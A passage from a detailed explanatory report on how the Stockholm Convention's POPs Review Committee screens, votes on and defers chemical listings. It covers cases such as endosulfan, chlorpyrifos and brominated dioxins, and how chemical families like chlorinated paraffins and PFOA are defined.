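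A refusal after the risk profile takes longer to overturn because the party must go to the COP twice. It first asks the COP to consider telling the committee to invite more information for up to one year. The committee then reconsiders the chemical, with a priority that the COP sets. If the committee refuses again, the party can challenge the decision at the following COP, which can order the committee to go on to the risk management evaluation.

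Suppose the committee refuses a chemical in autumn 2028 and the COP keeps meeting in the spring of odd-numbered years. The COP could call for more information in 2029 and overrule a second refusal in 2031. The committee could finish the risk management evaluation that autumn, in time for a listing in 2033. If the committee had accepted the chemical in 2028, the COP could have listed it in 2031, so even a successful challenge delays the listing by at least two years.

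In both cases the COP can overrule the committee's refusal, but the proposal still has to go through the remaining stages. This keeps governments from using the appeal to list a chemical that nobody has fully assessed. Companies and campaign groups cannot appeal, and governments can appeal only a refusal. A government that thinks the committee was wrong to advance a chemical must make its case in comments, in the later stages and at the COP. Like lenient screening, this imbalance is reasonable because a mistaken approval still faces further review.

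### How the committee votes

Under Article 19, the committee can vote on a recommendation only "as a last resort", once all efforts at consensus have failed. Adoption then requires two-thirds of the members present and voting, and the chair and vice-chair can vote too. If all 31 members vote, a recommendation needs 21 votes, so 11 members can block it.

Abstentions probably lower the number of votes required. Under the treaty, parties count as "present and voting" only if they vote for or against, and the committee generally follows the COP's rules of procedure. If seven of the 31 members abstained, 16 of the remaining 24 would be enough.

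The wording leaves some uncertainty about the earlier stages. Article 19 mentions only "recommendations", while Article 8 describes the committee as making decisions on the screening and the risk profile. Article 8 also provides only for advancing a proposal or setting it aside, not for deferring it, which is what the committee chose to do with the brominated dioxins.

### The work between meetings

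A week-long session is too short to write a risk profile, so most of the drafting happens between sessions. Under the Stockholm Convention's terms of reference, committee members may lead the drafting, and the committee may set up working groups for particular chemicals. At least one committee member must chair each group, which can also include invited experts and observers. The committee sets a work plan for each chemical and can invite up to 30 outside experts.

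For example, the committee formed a working group on brominated dioxins at its 2025 session, which ended on 3 October. The Stockholm Convention's *Call for information and follow-up to the twenty-first meeting* (2026) lists a letter of 2 March 2026 inviting comments on the draft risk profile. The secretariat scheduled a three-hour online meeting for 9 September to introduce the documents and take questions, twelve days before the committee was due to meet in Rome.

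Observers can therefore influence a report well before the committee decides on it, which favours organisations with the resources to follow the work all year. The terms provide for translating only the main documents, such as the risk profile and the committee's recommendation, into the six official UN languages, so experts who read the working language easily may also have an advantage in the drafting.

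### The shortest possible timetable

Article 8 sets no minimum length for the review, but notice periods in other rules do. Technical documents must go out at least three months before a committee meeting. The secretariat must also send the parties the text of a proposed listing at least six months before the COP that will consider it, because under Article 22 the notice period for treaty amendments also applies to changes to the three lists.

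If the proposal itself counts as a technical document, these waiting periods add up to 15 months, with three months before each of three committee meetings and six before the COP. That total includes no time to collect information or write the reports, and finishing in 15 months would require the committee to meet several times in a year. The committee's terms require at least one meeting a year, and in practice it holds one.

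The real minimum is much longer because the committee meets only once a year, in the autumn. The COP meets in the spring of odd-numbered years. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) covers the session of 28 April to 9 May 2025, and the next session should open in April 2027. If both bodies keep to this pattern and nothing goes wrong, the earliest dates are as follows.

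| Step | Proposal submitted by June 2026 | Proposal submitted by June 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | September 2026 | September 2027 |
| Risk profile | September 2027 | September 2028 |
| Risk management evaluation and recommendation | September 2028 | September 2029 |
| COP decision | April 2029 | April 2031 |
| Total time | 2 years 10 months | 3 years 10 months |

The shortest realistic time from nomination to a COP decision is thus about two years and ten months. The six-month notice fits into this schedule with little time to spare. If a committee session ends on 25 September and the COP opens on 19 April, the secretariat has 24 days to send out the text. The margin was narrower in 2008. According to EU Monitor, a website on European Union legislation, the parties received notice of nine recommended chemicals on 29 October, six months and five days before the COP opened.

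The effect of a delay depends on the year the review began. If the committee postpones a decision on a chemical screened in 2026 by one year, the recommendation misses the 2029 COP and has to wait until 2031. The same delay does not postpone the COP's decision on a chemical screened in 2027, because a recommendation in autumn 2030 still reaches the 2031 COP.

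## Disputed evidence and the use of votes, 2008 to 2026

A chemical's review can be delayed by a year at any stage if the experts disagree about the evidence. When the committee cannot agree, it can vote or defer the decision to its next session. It voted at all three stages on the insecticide endosulfan, but deferred decisions in later disputes over the insecticide chlorpyrifos and over brominated dioxins.

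### Endosulfan: three votes and a listing

Farmers sprayed endosulfan on cotton, tea, vegetables and many other crops. The European Union nominated it for listing in 2007. India was then the largest producer, and one of its manufacturers was state-owned, so a listing threatened an Indian industry as well as the supply of a cheap pesticide.

Endosulfan did not meet the numerical criteria for bioaccumulation. Its BCF in fish was roughly 1,000 to 3,000, against a cut-off of 5,000, and its log Kow was below 5. Its persistence depended on whether one also counted endosulfan sulfate, a breakdown product that is also toxic and lasts longer in soil. The half-life of the two together is much longer than that of endosulfan alone. Supporters of a listing relied on the alternative criteria in Annex D, as the committee had done for PFOS. Researchers had found endosulfan in Arctic air, water and wildlife,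 far from any treated field.

India did not accept that the amounts reaching remote places were likely to cause significant harm, and it argued that the committee should decide by consensus.

The procedural objection has some merit. A vote cannot establish how fast a chemical breaks down, and Article 19 may not allow votes on screening and the risk profile at all. But the committee votes on whether the measurements are good enough to meet a legal test, and experts who agree on every figure can still disagree about that. The treaty allows a vote as a last resort because experts may never settle such disagreements.

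The committee decided by majority vote in 2008 that endosulfan met the screening criteria, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. It also adopted the risk profile and the final recommendation by majority vote. The COP listed endosulfan in Annex A in April 2011, with exemptions for particular crops and pests. The listing came two and a half years after the screening decision, which is about as fast as the meeting schedule allows.

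The Bulletin's short history of the committee mentions no majority votes on any other chemical. The COP itself voted in 2015, when it listed the wood preservative pentachlorophenol over India's objection.

### UV-328: does plastic count as transport?

UV-328 absorbs ultraviolet light and protects plastics, paints and car parts from fading and cracking in the sun. Andreas Buser of Switzerland, who presented the draft risk management evaluation in 2022, told the committee that manufacturers had produced UV-328 for half a century, in quantities above 1,000 tonnes a year (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *18th Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee*, 2022).

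The dispute was over how UV-328 reaches remote places. Most of the older POPs travel as vapour or on fine dust, and the criterion of a two-day half-life in air was designed for them. UV-328 can travel inside plastic that floats out to sea and breaks into fragments, which seabirds may swallow. The additive is not chemically bonded to the plastic, so some of it can leak out in a bird's stomach and enter its tissues. The bird may by then be thousands of kilometres from where someone threw the plastic away.

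Annex D refers to transport by air, water or migratory species and does not mention plastic. One can argue that these terms already cover it, because plastic fragments drift on ocean currents and many seabirds migrate. It also makes no difference to an Arctic animal whether a pollutant arrived as a gas or in a piece of plastic.

One objection to counting transport in plastic debris is that the criterion is meant to separate chemicals that travel far from those that don't. If a chemical can qualify because debris carries it, almost any long-lived additive in a common plastic will qualify, and the criterion will exclude very little. The amounts that leak out along the way may also be tiny. The objection is fair if the transport criterion is considered alone, but an additive must still pass the tests for persistence, bioaccumulation and harm, and the amounts are a matter for the risk profile.

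In January 2021 the committee agreed that UV-328 met the screening criteria, although members still had questions about whether plastic and seabirds could carry it long distances. The committee also decided to prepare a guidance document on long-range transport. In January 2022 it agreed that UV-328 warranted global action, and in September it recommended listing the chemical. The COP listed it in Annex A in 2023.

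The committee thus advanced UV-328 first and worked out the general rule afterwards. That is an awkward order for a body meant to apply fixed criteria, since the guidance was likely to fit a decision members had already made. Waiting would also have had a drawback, because the chemical was still in production. The guidance has since affected another case. When members doubted in 2025 that brominated dioxins could travel far, Timo Seppälä of Finland pointed out that the committee's recently adopted documents on transport included plastics as a mechanism.

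### Chlorpyrifos: a deferral that cost no time

Chlorpyrifos is an organophosphate insecticide, which attacks the nervous system. People use it on crops and cattle, in homes, against termites and in public health campaigns. The committee agreed in January 2022 that chlorpyrifos met the screening criteria. In September, some members questioned how severe its effects were and did not accept that its long-range transport would lead to adverse effects, and the committee deferred the risk profile.

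Chlorpyrifos can harm people who live or work near it. Campaign groups told the committee about damage to children's development and nervous systems, and about risks to pregnant women. Much of that evidence concerned exposure at work and at home, whereas the risk profile has to address the much smaller amounts that reach distant places. The groups also raised contamination of the Arctic, including the traditional foods of Indigenous Peoples.

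The committee adopted the risk profile for chlorpyrifos in October 2023, a year late, but the delay did not change the date of the listing. Two groups of chemicals, the medium-chain chlorinated paraffins and the long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids, had passed the same stage in 2022, and the COP listed all three together in 2025. Even if chlorpyrifos had also passed that stage in 2022, the committee would have completed its final evaluation in October 2023, several months after that year's COP.

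By 2024 the argument had moved to costs. Caren Rauert of Germany, who drafted the risk management evaluation, reported that 42 countries had already banned chlorpyrifos and that alternatives existed for every use, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *20th Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2024). Seven members wanted a listing without exemptions. An observer from China replied that the alternatives cost three to four times as much and worked less well.

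The chair, Peter Dawson, asked for a scientific basis for each exemption and held up China's written submissions as an example. John Mumbo of Kenya asked how members from countries without the same capacity were supposed to produce such papers. Asking for evidence is reasonable for a scientific committee, but it favours governments that can pay for the research, and a poor country may need a pesticide just as much.

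The final recommendation included exemptions for uses that China (rice, citrus and peanuts), India (locusts) and Kenya (ticks on cattle) had raised. It also exempted use against sugarcane beetles and to protect building foundations from termites and borers. It left out cotton, which mattered to Cameroon, and maize, which Bondi Nyuma Gevao of Sierra Leone had requested. Victorine Pinas of Suriname, who chaired the negotiations on the text, said her group had discussed both crops thoroughly and found affordable alternatives.

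Joswa Aoudou of Cameroon asked for his reservations to go into the meeting report and noted that governments could reopen the exemptions at the COP, but he did not stop the decision. Consensus in such bodies usually means that no member insists on blocking the result, even if some disagree with it.

### Brominated dioxins: the evidence in 2025

Switzerland nominated a group of brominated dioxins and furans for Annex C, according to the UK government's background to the review. People make these chemicals on purpose only in tiny amounts for research. Otherwise, they form when people burn or recycle waste in uncontrolled conditions, when factories produce brominated flame retardants, and when manufacturers shape plastics with heat. They resemble the chlorinated dioxins on the treaty's original list, but have bromine atoms in place of some or all of the chlorine.

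The evidence was patchy because the group was so large. Bromine and chlorine atoms can attach to the basic molecule in many combinations, each called a congener. Buser, by then the Swiss member of the committee, drafted the risk profile and said that up to 4,200 congeners were theoretically possible, far more than anyone had studied. He was confident that congeners with four to eight of these atoms were persistent, but less sure about those with two or three. He thought those with a single bromine atom were unlikely to qualify.

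The draft filled the gaps on toxicity and bioaccumulation using read-across, which means inferring the properties of an untested chemical from those of a similar tested one. Chlorinated dioxins do much of their damage by binding to a receptor, a protein in the cells of people and animals. An observer from Austria said the inference was acceptable because brominated dioxins bind to the same receptor. Xuezhi Xiao, the Chinese member, replied that read-across could introduce uncertainty. Amit Raj of India pointed to a lack of laboratory and epidemiological studies.

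Read-across is more convincing for some properties than for others. A shared receptor is a good reason to expect similar poisoning, but not similar persistence, which depends on how sunlight, microbes and chemical reactions break a molecule down. Carbon's bond with bromine is also weaker than its bond with chlorine. Xiao accepted that congeners with four or more bromine or chlorine atoms seemed persistent enough. Limiting the proposal to those congeners, as the United States suggested, would have removed the weakest part of the case but left the arguments over transport and harm unsettled.

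Xiao complained that the conclusion on transport rested on indirect evidence. He said it was unclear whether the molecules could travel far except in migratory species. An observer from Russia rejected models as a substitute for experiments. Martien Janssen of the Netherlands agreed that the molecules could reach remote regions, but questioned how much this mattered and noted the lack of information on natural sources such as fires.

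Annex D allows both models and migratory species as evidence of transport, so Xiao's point was not enough to show that the criterion was unmet. Janssen's doubts were more serious, because a trace of a chemical in a remote place may do no harm, and some of it may have come from a nearby fire.

More evidence was available by August 2026, when the Emirati state news agency WAM summarised a UN report on these chemicals in *اجتماع أممي مرتقب في روما يبحث التأثيرات السلبية للملوثات العضوية الثابتة*. Researchers had found them in pilot whales around the Faroe Islands, in seals and whales in the Baltic Sea, and in Antarctic soil from bird colonies. The Baltic finding adds little evidence of long-range transport, because industrial countries surround that sea. The Antarctic finding is stronger evidence, and the birds themselves may have carried the chemicals there.

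The evidence of danger to people came mostly from elsewhere. The International Pollutants Elimination Network told the committee that young children might already be eating more than the tolerable weekly amount of these chemicals. WAM gives the European limit as 2 picograms (trillionths of a gram) per kilogram of body weight a week, or 30 picograms for a child of 15 kilograms, with each dioxin weighted by its toxicity. WAM reports that the human body takes one to eleven years to get rid of half of what it has absorbed.

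These figures are good reason to worry about what children eat, but they do not show where the chemicals came from. A child who lives near a scrapyard where people burn old cables may take in most of the chemicals from that source. So there was evidence that the chemicals travelled and that they were dangerous, but much less evidence that the amounts that had travelled were causing the harm.

### Who has to prove what

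On the last day, Nosiku Munyinda of Zambia asked the opponents for evidence that the criteria were not met. Munyinda later said they could not provide any, that the available studies were clear, and that a lack of scientific certainty should not hold back the proposal. Xiao answered that the "burden of proof" lay with those who wanted the proposal to advance.

The treaty supports part of each position. Xiao was right that a proposal does not succeed merely because nobody can disprove it. But under the precaution clause, proponents do not have to remove all doubt, and some of Xiao's demands came close to requiring that. He wanted studies of cancer in humans, which can take decades. He also wanted the committee to rule out local sources of pollution, which can hardly be done completely when the chemical is a by-product of fire. It would be fairer to ask for evidence that local sources cannot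 explain most of what researchers find in remote places.

Seppälä pointed out that the treaty requires significant effects on human health or the environment, and Dawson confirmed that either was enough. This should have narrowed the dispute, because missing studies of human cancer would not matter if the chemicals were likely to harm whales or seabirds.

Two other objections were weaker. Raj quoted studies according to which "little is known about these substances", but he had not submitted them for the draft or raised them in the smaller negotiating group. Dawson ruled that the full committee could not discuss papers its members had not seen. Xiao also argued that the controls on chlorinated dioxins already dealt with the brominated ones, and that separate monitoring would cost a lot for little benefit. He may well be right, since a better incinerator should produce less of both, but the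 committee considers controls and costs at the next stage.

### The refusal to vote

Members negotiated until late on Friday afternoon, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 3 October 2025* (2025). Dawson then told the full committee that it could either defer the risk profile or adopt it now, collect more information and amend the text later if necessary.

Fifteen members spoke for adoption: the experts from Argentina, Armenia, Belgium, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Czechia, Eswatini, Finland, Guyana, Japan, Poland, Suriname, Switzerland and Zambia. Raj, Xiao and Hassan Azhar of the Maldives had already said that the evidence did not convince them. Raj asked how the committee could adopt something without consensus, and what would happen if the extra information never arrived. Xiao said he was against voting and objected even to choosing between options, because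 that might look like a vote. Raj cited the deferral of chlorpyrifos as a precedent.

Dawson concluded that there was no consensus, and the committee deferred the decision to September 2026. At Buser's suggestion, it asked for information on the link between long-range transport and harm, and on effects on human health.

It is not entirely clear how much the members had agreed on by then. The BRS Conventions announced agreement on all the criteria, but the Earth Negotiations Bulletin wrote that the chair of the smaller group reported that members could not agree on whether the criteria for transport and harm to human health were met. Buser said that only one member disputed a criterion, the one on human health, and two others recalled general agreement that some congeners met all the criteria. Most likely, nearly everyone accepted the case for some of the chemicals, but a few members did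 not accept it for all of them or did not think the amounts in remote places were harmful.

A vote to list the chemical would have needed a two-thirds majority, not counting abstentions, which means at least twice as many votes in favour as against. Thirty members attended the session. If all of them were still in the room, and the fifteen supporters and three objectors had voted as they had spoken, the result would have depended on the other twelve.

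| How the other twelve vote | For | Against | Share in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All abstain | 15 | 3 | 83% | Passes |
| 4 against, 8 abstain | 15 | 7 | 68% | Passes |
| 5 against, 7 abstain | 15 | 8 | 65% | Fails |
| 5 for, 7 against | 20 | 10 | 67% | Passes |
| 4 for, 8 against | 19 | 11 | 63% | Fails |

Nobody knows how those twelve would have voted. The fifteen named supporters were only half of those present, so they could not have carried the decision alone if everyone had voted. But Dawson observed that most members wanted to approve the risk profile, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin described those who were unconvinced as "very few", so the profile would probably have passed a vote. Some of the supporters may have disliked voting as much as Xiao did, though, and there is no report that any of them asked for a vote.

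### The September 2026 session

The POPs Review Committee was due to return to the question in Rome from 21 to 25 September 2026. Its revised draft risk profile still covered both brominated and mixed dioxins and furans. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin expected members to decide whether the group of chemicals met the criteria for global action.

Web and news searches in early October 2026 found no record of what the committee decided about the group. It may have adopted the risk profile, deferred it again or taken a vote.

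The 2025 deferral delayed a possible listing by longer than the chlorpyrifos deferral did. If the committee had adopted the risk profile in 2025, it could have finished the next stage in September 2026, in time for the COP in April 2027. If it adopted the profile in 2026, it would make its final recommendation in 2027, and the COP could not act on it until 2029. If it deferred again, to 2027, it could still make a recommendation in autumn 2028, in time for the 2029 COP. Members who wanted more time in 2026 could therefore have had another year without delaying the listing further, provided nothing else went wrong.

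### Does consensus obstruct the science or hold the treaty together?

Campaigners have good reason to see the 2025 outcome as obstruction. Three of the thirty members stopped a decision that fifteen others had publicly supported, and one of the three relied on studies he had not shared. The treaty provides for a vote so that a few members cannot block a decision. Xiao called deferral the usual option when there is no consensus. If the committee always defers, it never votes, even as a "last resort", and each member has something close to a veto, which the governments did not write into the treaty.

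Such delays can last for years. The committee decided to draft a risk profile for short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals, at its second meeting in 2006, but did not recommend listing them until its twelfth, in 2016. Some deferrals are resolved sooner. Dechlorane Plus, a flame retardant, stayed at the risk profile stage in January 2021 because members disagreed about its adverse effects, but a year later they agreed that it warranted global action.

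The case for consensus depends on who has to carry out the decisions. When the committee discussed controls on Dechlorane Plus in 2022, the only known remaining manufacturer was in China, and China said it would end production in 2026. A Chinese observer told the 2025 session that the country had stopped making PFOS. Other governments could not have closed those factories. Listing brominated dioxins would require each country to deal with its own incinerators, smelters and recycling yards, and the listing would achieve little if the countries with the most of them ignored it.

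This is a good reason to try hard to persuade China and India, but it is not evidence that either country would leave the treaty if it lost a vote. India lost three votes on endosulfan and one on pentachlorophenol, and it still had an expert on the committee in 2025. A vote among the experts does not bind any country. The COP has to approve the listing, and for both India and China a new listing takes effect only if they ratify it. The more realistic danger is that a government that loses the argument in the committee will not ratify the listing. The need to keep producers on board also does not explain all the resistance in 2025, since some of it came from the Maldives, which is not a major industrial power.

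The first deferral was defensible because the gap in the evidence was real, and the committee specified what information it wanted and set a date for reconsidering the draft. A second deferral would be harder to justify if the revised draft filled most of that gap and the same members still objected. Those members would have had a year to submit their own studies, and experts who disagree about how much proof is enough may keep disagreeing whatever the next study finds. The endosulfan case shows that the committee can settle such a disagreement by voting and still keep the losing side participating.

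## Chemical families and substitutes, 2006 to 2026

The brominated dioxins were hard to assess partly because the proposal covered thousands of possible molecules. Governments nominate such large groups because when a single molecule is listed, manufacturers often switch to a closely related one.

A chemical in the same family as a listed one has nearly the same structure, so it can usually do the same job in the same factory equipment. But structure also affects how slowly a chemical breaks down and whether it builds up in animals, so the substitute may well be a persistent organic pollutant (POP) too. A flame retardant that has to last as long as a television will probably also last a long time in river mud. Regulators call replacing one harmful chemical with another "regrettable substitution".

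The substitute then has to go through the whole review, which takes nearly three years at best. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported in 2025 that chemical production was growing by about 3.5% a year, fast enough to double in 20 years, and that only a small fraction of the chemicals on the market had undergone a risk assessment. The COP had listed 22 POPs on the committee's advice in about 20 years. If each listing had covered only one molecule, manufacturers could easily have kept switching to unlisted substitutes.

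### Two chains of substitutes

Chlorinated paraffins are chains of carbon atoms in which chlorine has replaced some of the hydrogen. They come as mixtures, which the industry classifies as short-chain (10 to 13 carbon atoms), medium-chain (14 to 17) and long-chain (18 or more). Manufacturers used the short-chain ones in metalworking fluids, and in plastics and rubber to make them softer and less flammable.

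Medium-chain paraffins are used for much the same purposes. *From Raincoats To Conveyor Belts* (Frittelli Davies, 2026) lists their uses in metalworking fluids, PVC pipes and cables, toys, sealants, leather goods and the conveyor belts of underground coal mines.

The committee reviewed the short-chain paraffins from 2006 to 2016, and the COP listed them in 2017. The committee agreed only in January 2022 that the medium-chain paraffins met the screening criteria, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 September* (2025). It asked for more work on how to define them in 2023 and recommended a listing in 2024, and the COP listed them in 2025. A manufacturer that had switched from short-chain to medium-chain paraffins in 2006 could have sold them for 19 years before the COP listed them.

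Long-chain paraffins are still not on the treaty's lists, so manufacturers could make the same kind of switch again. European carmakers told the committee in 2025 that they struggled to get information about long-chain paraffins from their suppliers, because no law requires anyone to track these chemicals.

The other chain consists of flame retardants. Polybrominated diphenyl ethers (PBDEs) have two rings of carbon atoms with an oxygen atom between them, and up to ten bromine atoms attached to the rings. In 2009 the COP listed pentaBDE and octaBDE, two commercial mixtures made up mostly of PBDEs with fewer than ten bromine atoms. DecaBDE, which has ten, stayed on the market.

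Factories made 1.1 to 1.25 million tonnes of decaBDE between 1970 and 2005, about as much as the world had made of PCBs, according to the POPs Review Committee's *Risk profile on decabromodiphenyl ether (commercial mixture, c-decaBDE)* (2014). Manufacturers used decaBDE in computer and television casings, cables, pipes, carpets, and textiles for furniture, public buildings and transport. Norway nominated it in May 2013, and the COP listed it in 2017. Part of the case against decaBDE was that it loses bromine atoms in the environment and in animals, turning into PBDEs that the treaty already covered. The committee saw no need to assess those breakdown products again.

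The main replacement for decaBDE was decabromodiphenylethane (DBDPE). It has the same two rings and ten bromine atoms, but two carbon atoms link the rings instead of one oxygen atom. According to pinfa's *DBDPE brominated FR designated SVHC*, manufacturers introduced it in the 1990s as a "drop-in substitute", meaning that factories could use it with little change to their process. pinfa is a trade association for competing flame retardants and has an interest in criticising DBDPE, but Norway's nomination also describes DBDPE as a substitute for decaBDE. According to the National Law Review's summary of the nomination, production and use of DBDPE have grown over the past decade, largely because it replaced decaBDE. Annual imports registered in the European Union are between 10,000 and 100,000 tons.

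The POPs Review Committee noted that people have used "DBDPE" as an abbreviation for both chemicals, so the term could refer to either one in an old safety document. Customs officers and buyers need the registry number, a unique code for each substance, to tell them apart.

### The nominations of 2026

Norway nominated DBDPE together with a related substance, which the Stockholm Convention identifies as "1,1'-ethane-1,2-diylbisbenzene, brominated". This name describes the two rings and the carbon link but not the number of bromine atoms, so it presumably covers versions with fewer than DBDPE's ten. If only DBDPE were listed, a manufacturer might avoid the listing by adding slightly less bromine.

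The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA, 2025) reported that its committee of member states had identified DBDPE as a substance of very high concern because it is very persistent and very bioaccumulative. Canada and Australia have adopted or announced bans with exemptions, while the United States is still assessing DBDPE.

The European Union nominated bis(2-ethylhexyl) tetrabromophthalate (TBPH) and all its isomers, which are molecules with the same atoms in a different arrangement. TBPH is a flame retardant and softener used in wire and cable insulation, building materials and upholstery foam. The European Economic Area makes or imports 100 to 1,000 tonnes of it a year, much less than of DBDPE, and industry has said that many countries no longer make or use it.

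A substitute can come from a different chemical family. Companies sold TBPH as a replacement for certain PBDEs, although it has only one ring, four bromine atoms and two long side chains. No reasonable definition of the PBDEs would have included TBPH, so it would have needed a separate nomination even under a broad listing.

The committee was due to screen both chemicals at its September 2026 session, but searches in early October found no record of its decision on either. Even if both passed, the COP could list them in 2029 at the earliest, twelve years after it listed decaBDE.

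### Defining a family by size and chlorine content

Since 2017 the COP has listed five relevant chemical families. The last three in the table are fluorinated chemicals in the same broad class as PFOS.

| Family | Year listed | What belongs to it |
|---|---|---|
| Short-chain chlorinated paraffins | 2017 | Chains of 10 to 13 carbon atoms, more than 48% chlorine by weight |
| Medium-chain chlorinated paraffins | 2025 | Chains of 14 to 17 carbon atoms, at least 45% chlorine by weight |
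| Perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA) | 2019 | An acid with 8 carbon atoms, its salts, and substances that break down into it |
| Perfluorohexane sulfonic acid (PFHxS) | 2022 | An acid with 6 carbon atoms and a sulfur group, its salts, and substances that may break down into it |
| Long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids (PFCAs) | 2025 | Acids with 9 to 21 carbon atoms, their salts, and substances that may break down into them |

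Whether a paraffin belongs to the medium-chain family depends on how many carbon atoms it has and how much of its weight is chlorine. For example, a molecule with 14 carbon atoms, 25 hydrogen atoms and 5 chlorine atoms is in the family. Using standard atomic weights, the carbon weighs 168.2, the hydrogen 25.2 and the chlorine 177.3, which makes 370.6 after rounding. The chain has the right length, and the chlorine content is 47.8%, above the 45% threshold. If hydrogen replaces one of the chlorine atoms, the chlorine content falls to 42.2% and the molecule is outside the family.

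The same calculation gives different results for longer chains, because the extra carbon and hydrogen dilute the chlorine.

| Carbon atoms | Chlorine content with 5 chlorine atoms | Chlorine content with 6 chlorine atoms |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 47.8% (inside) | 52.5% (inside) |
| 15 | 46.1% (inside) | 50.8% (inside) |
| 16 | 44.5% (outside) | 49.1% (inside) |
| 17 | 43.0% (outside) | 47.6% (inside) |

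Such a definition is precise, but its limits do not match any sudden change in how the molecules behave. A molecule with 44.5% chlorine is probably not much safer than one with 46.1%. The definitions also leave a gap between the two paraffin families. A molecule with 12 carbon atoms and 4 chlorine atoms has too little chlorine (46.0%) for the short-chain definition and too short a chain for the medium-chain one.

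### The 3% limit for medium-chain paraffins

Companies sell these molecules only in mixtures. Chlorine attaches to the chains fairly randomly, so a product with an average chlorine content of 42% will contain some molecules above 45%. A long-chain product may also contain some chains of 17 carbon atoms. If the ban had covered products containing any amount of the listed molecules, much of the remaining trade in chlorinated paraffins might have become illegal.

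The COP therefore limited the listing to substances and mixtures in which the listed molecules make up more than 3% of the weight. Several committee members, including Xuezhi Xiao of China and Timo Seppälä of Finland, recalled in 2025 that the limit was meant to make the listing easier for countries to ratify. Kazuhide Kimbara of Japan said the figure reflected what production processes could technically achieve, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. These explanations are compatible, since a government is less likely to ratify a listing if its factories cannot comply.

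The limit does not mark a safe level, because a listed molecule has the same properties whether it makes up 2% or 20% of a product. Xiao and Magdalena Frydrych of Poland therefore saw no point in gathering more evidence on the hazards of molecules present below the limit, since the committee and the COP had already agreed that the molecules met the criteria.

Alaska Community Action on Toxics wanted a limit of 0.1% for all the listed molecules combined. Under that limit, a factory that sells 10,000 tonnes of long-chain paraffins a year could include up to 10 tonnes of the listed molecules, compared with 300 tonnes under the present limit. Amit Raj of India thought the review should instead consider longer or additional exemptions, given the many uses of medium-chain paraffins and the cost of developing replacements.

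The COP is supposed to review the limit at its fourteenth meeting, expected in 2029. Valentina Bertato of Belgium suggested finding out whether manufacturers can make paraffins with less of the listed molecules. That seems the right thing to investigate, because if the limit depends on what factories can do, it should fall as they improve. Several members preferred to start in 2027, when countries would have some experience of applying the listing. The committee put off agreeing on the terms of the review until its 2026 session.

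Companies that buy paraffins in finished parts can't tell whether a part is above the limit without asking their suppliers. An association of aerospace manufacturers identified 82 registry numbers that its members have to ask about, along with long-chain products that might contain medium-chain molecules.

### Salts and related compounds

A definition based on size would not work well for PFOA. When a PFOA salt dissolves in water, it releases the same electrically charged molecule as the acid. A treaty that listed only the acid would let factories keep using the salts, with the same result for the environment.

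The PFOA listing covers "related compounds", which are substances that degrade to PFOA. Many stain-resistant coatings and the chemicals used to make them contain a fluorinated chain attached to another group of atoms. Microbes or sunlight can break down that group but not the chain, which may leave PFOA. To make the rule easier to apply, the listing includes any substance with seven fully fluorinated carbon atoms attached to another carbon atom, apart from some named exceptions.

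The PFOA listing covers perfluorooctyl iodide but makes an exception for perfluorooctyl bromide, a nearly identical chemical. Both have a chain of eight fully fluorinated carbon atoms, with an iodine atom at the end of one and a bromine atom at the end of the other. Because the iodide is listed, manufacturers need an exemption to turn it into the bromide, which drug companies use in making inhalers. The bromide is presumably excluded because carbon bonds more strongly with bromine than with iodine, which makes the bromide much less likely to break down into PFOA.

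This kind of definition requires less evidence of harm than a family based on similarity. The case for the brominated dioxins relied partly on read-across from the chlorinated ones. For a PFOA-related compound, scientists only have to show that it turns into PFOA, which the committee has already found harmful. But that can be difficult, because the breakdown may take years and depend on conditions that are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. A phrase such as "may break down" also leaves room for argument about how much has to break down, and how soon.

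### The dispute over indicative lists

The committee compiles indicative lists of the names and registry numbers of substances in the PFOA, PFHxS and long-chain PFCA families. Customs officers need these lists because they cannot carry out a degradation study on a drum of liquid. The lists are not exhaustive, so a substance can fall within a family's definition without appearing on them.

Xiao asked in 2025 whether these lists were part of the treaty and whether the COP had to adopt them. He pointed out that some substances were on both the PFOA and the long-chain PFCA lists, and warned that this could confuse governments and put them in breach of their obligations. Andreas Buser of Switzerland and an observer from the United States replied that the lists were only guidance. The chair, Peter Dawson, said the legal obligation came from the definition in the listing.

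Dawson's answer must be legally correct, since only the COP can amend the annexes. If the committee could add a substance by putting it on an indicative list, it could bind governments without their consent. But Xiao's concern was reasonable in practice. A company that finds its product on the list will probably assume it is banned, and a company that doesn't may assume its product is not banned. Duplication also matters because the two families have different exemptions, so a user would not know which ones apply.

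An observer from Sweden said that certain fluorinated aldehydes and ketones did not belong with the long-chain PFCAs. John Mumbo of Kenya wanted the lists to include the uses of each substance, to help officials who know what a product is for but not what is in it. Buser said that would be impossible for so many substances. The trade association Plastics Europe asked for standard methods of analysis because laboratories still struggle to detect the substances.

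Xiao also objected to a separate list for PFOS, arguing that the treaty already defined PFOS clearly and that the committee had no mandate to add a list. Martien Janssen of the Netherlands believed the committee did have that mandate. Dawson explained that the PFOS list came out of the work on PFOA, because the PFOA definition excludes PFOS and its salts. The committee removed the reference to the PFOS list and adopted the rest of the decision.

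The legal status of the lists remained unsettled, and Xiao suggested that the COP might have to clarify it. According to the Stockholm Convention, the secretariat published a new version on 28 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The lists were on the agenda again that September.

### Narrow and broad definitions

The main types of definition differ in what they include, what the committee has to prove and how easily a government can enforce them.

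| Definition | What it includes | Evidence the committee needs | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One molecule | That molecule only | Tests or monitoring data for it | Fairly easy: one structure and usually one registry number |
| A range of sizes, as for the paraffins | Every molecule within the limits | Data on some members, and good reason to think the others are similar | Harder: laboratories must separate complex mixtures and measure the listed part |
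| A chemical and whatever breaks down into it, as for PFOA | The chemical, its salts and its sources | Proof of harm for the final product, and evidence that other substances turn into it | Hardest: nobody has a complete list, so officials depend on structures and guidance |

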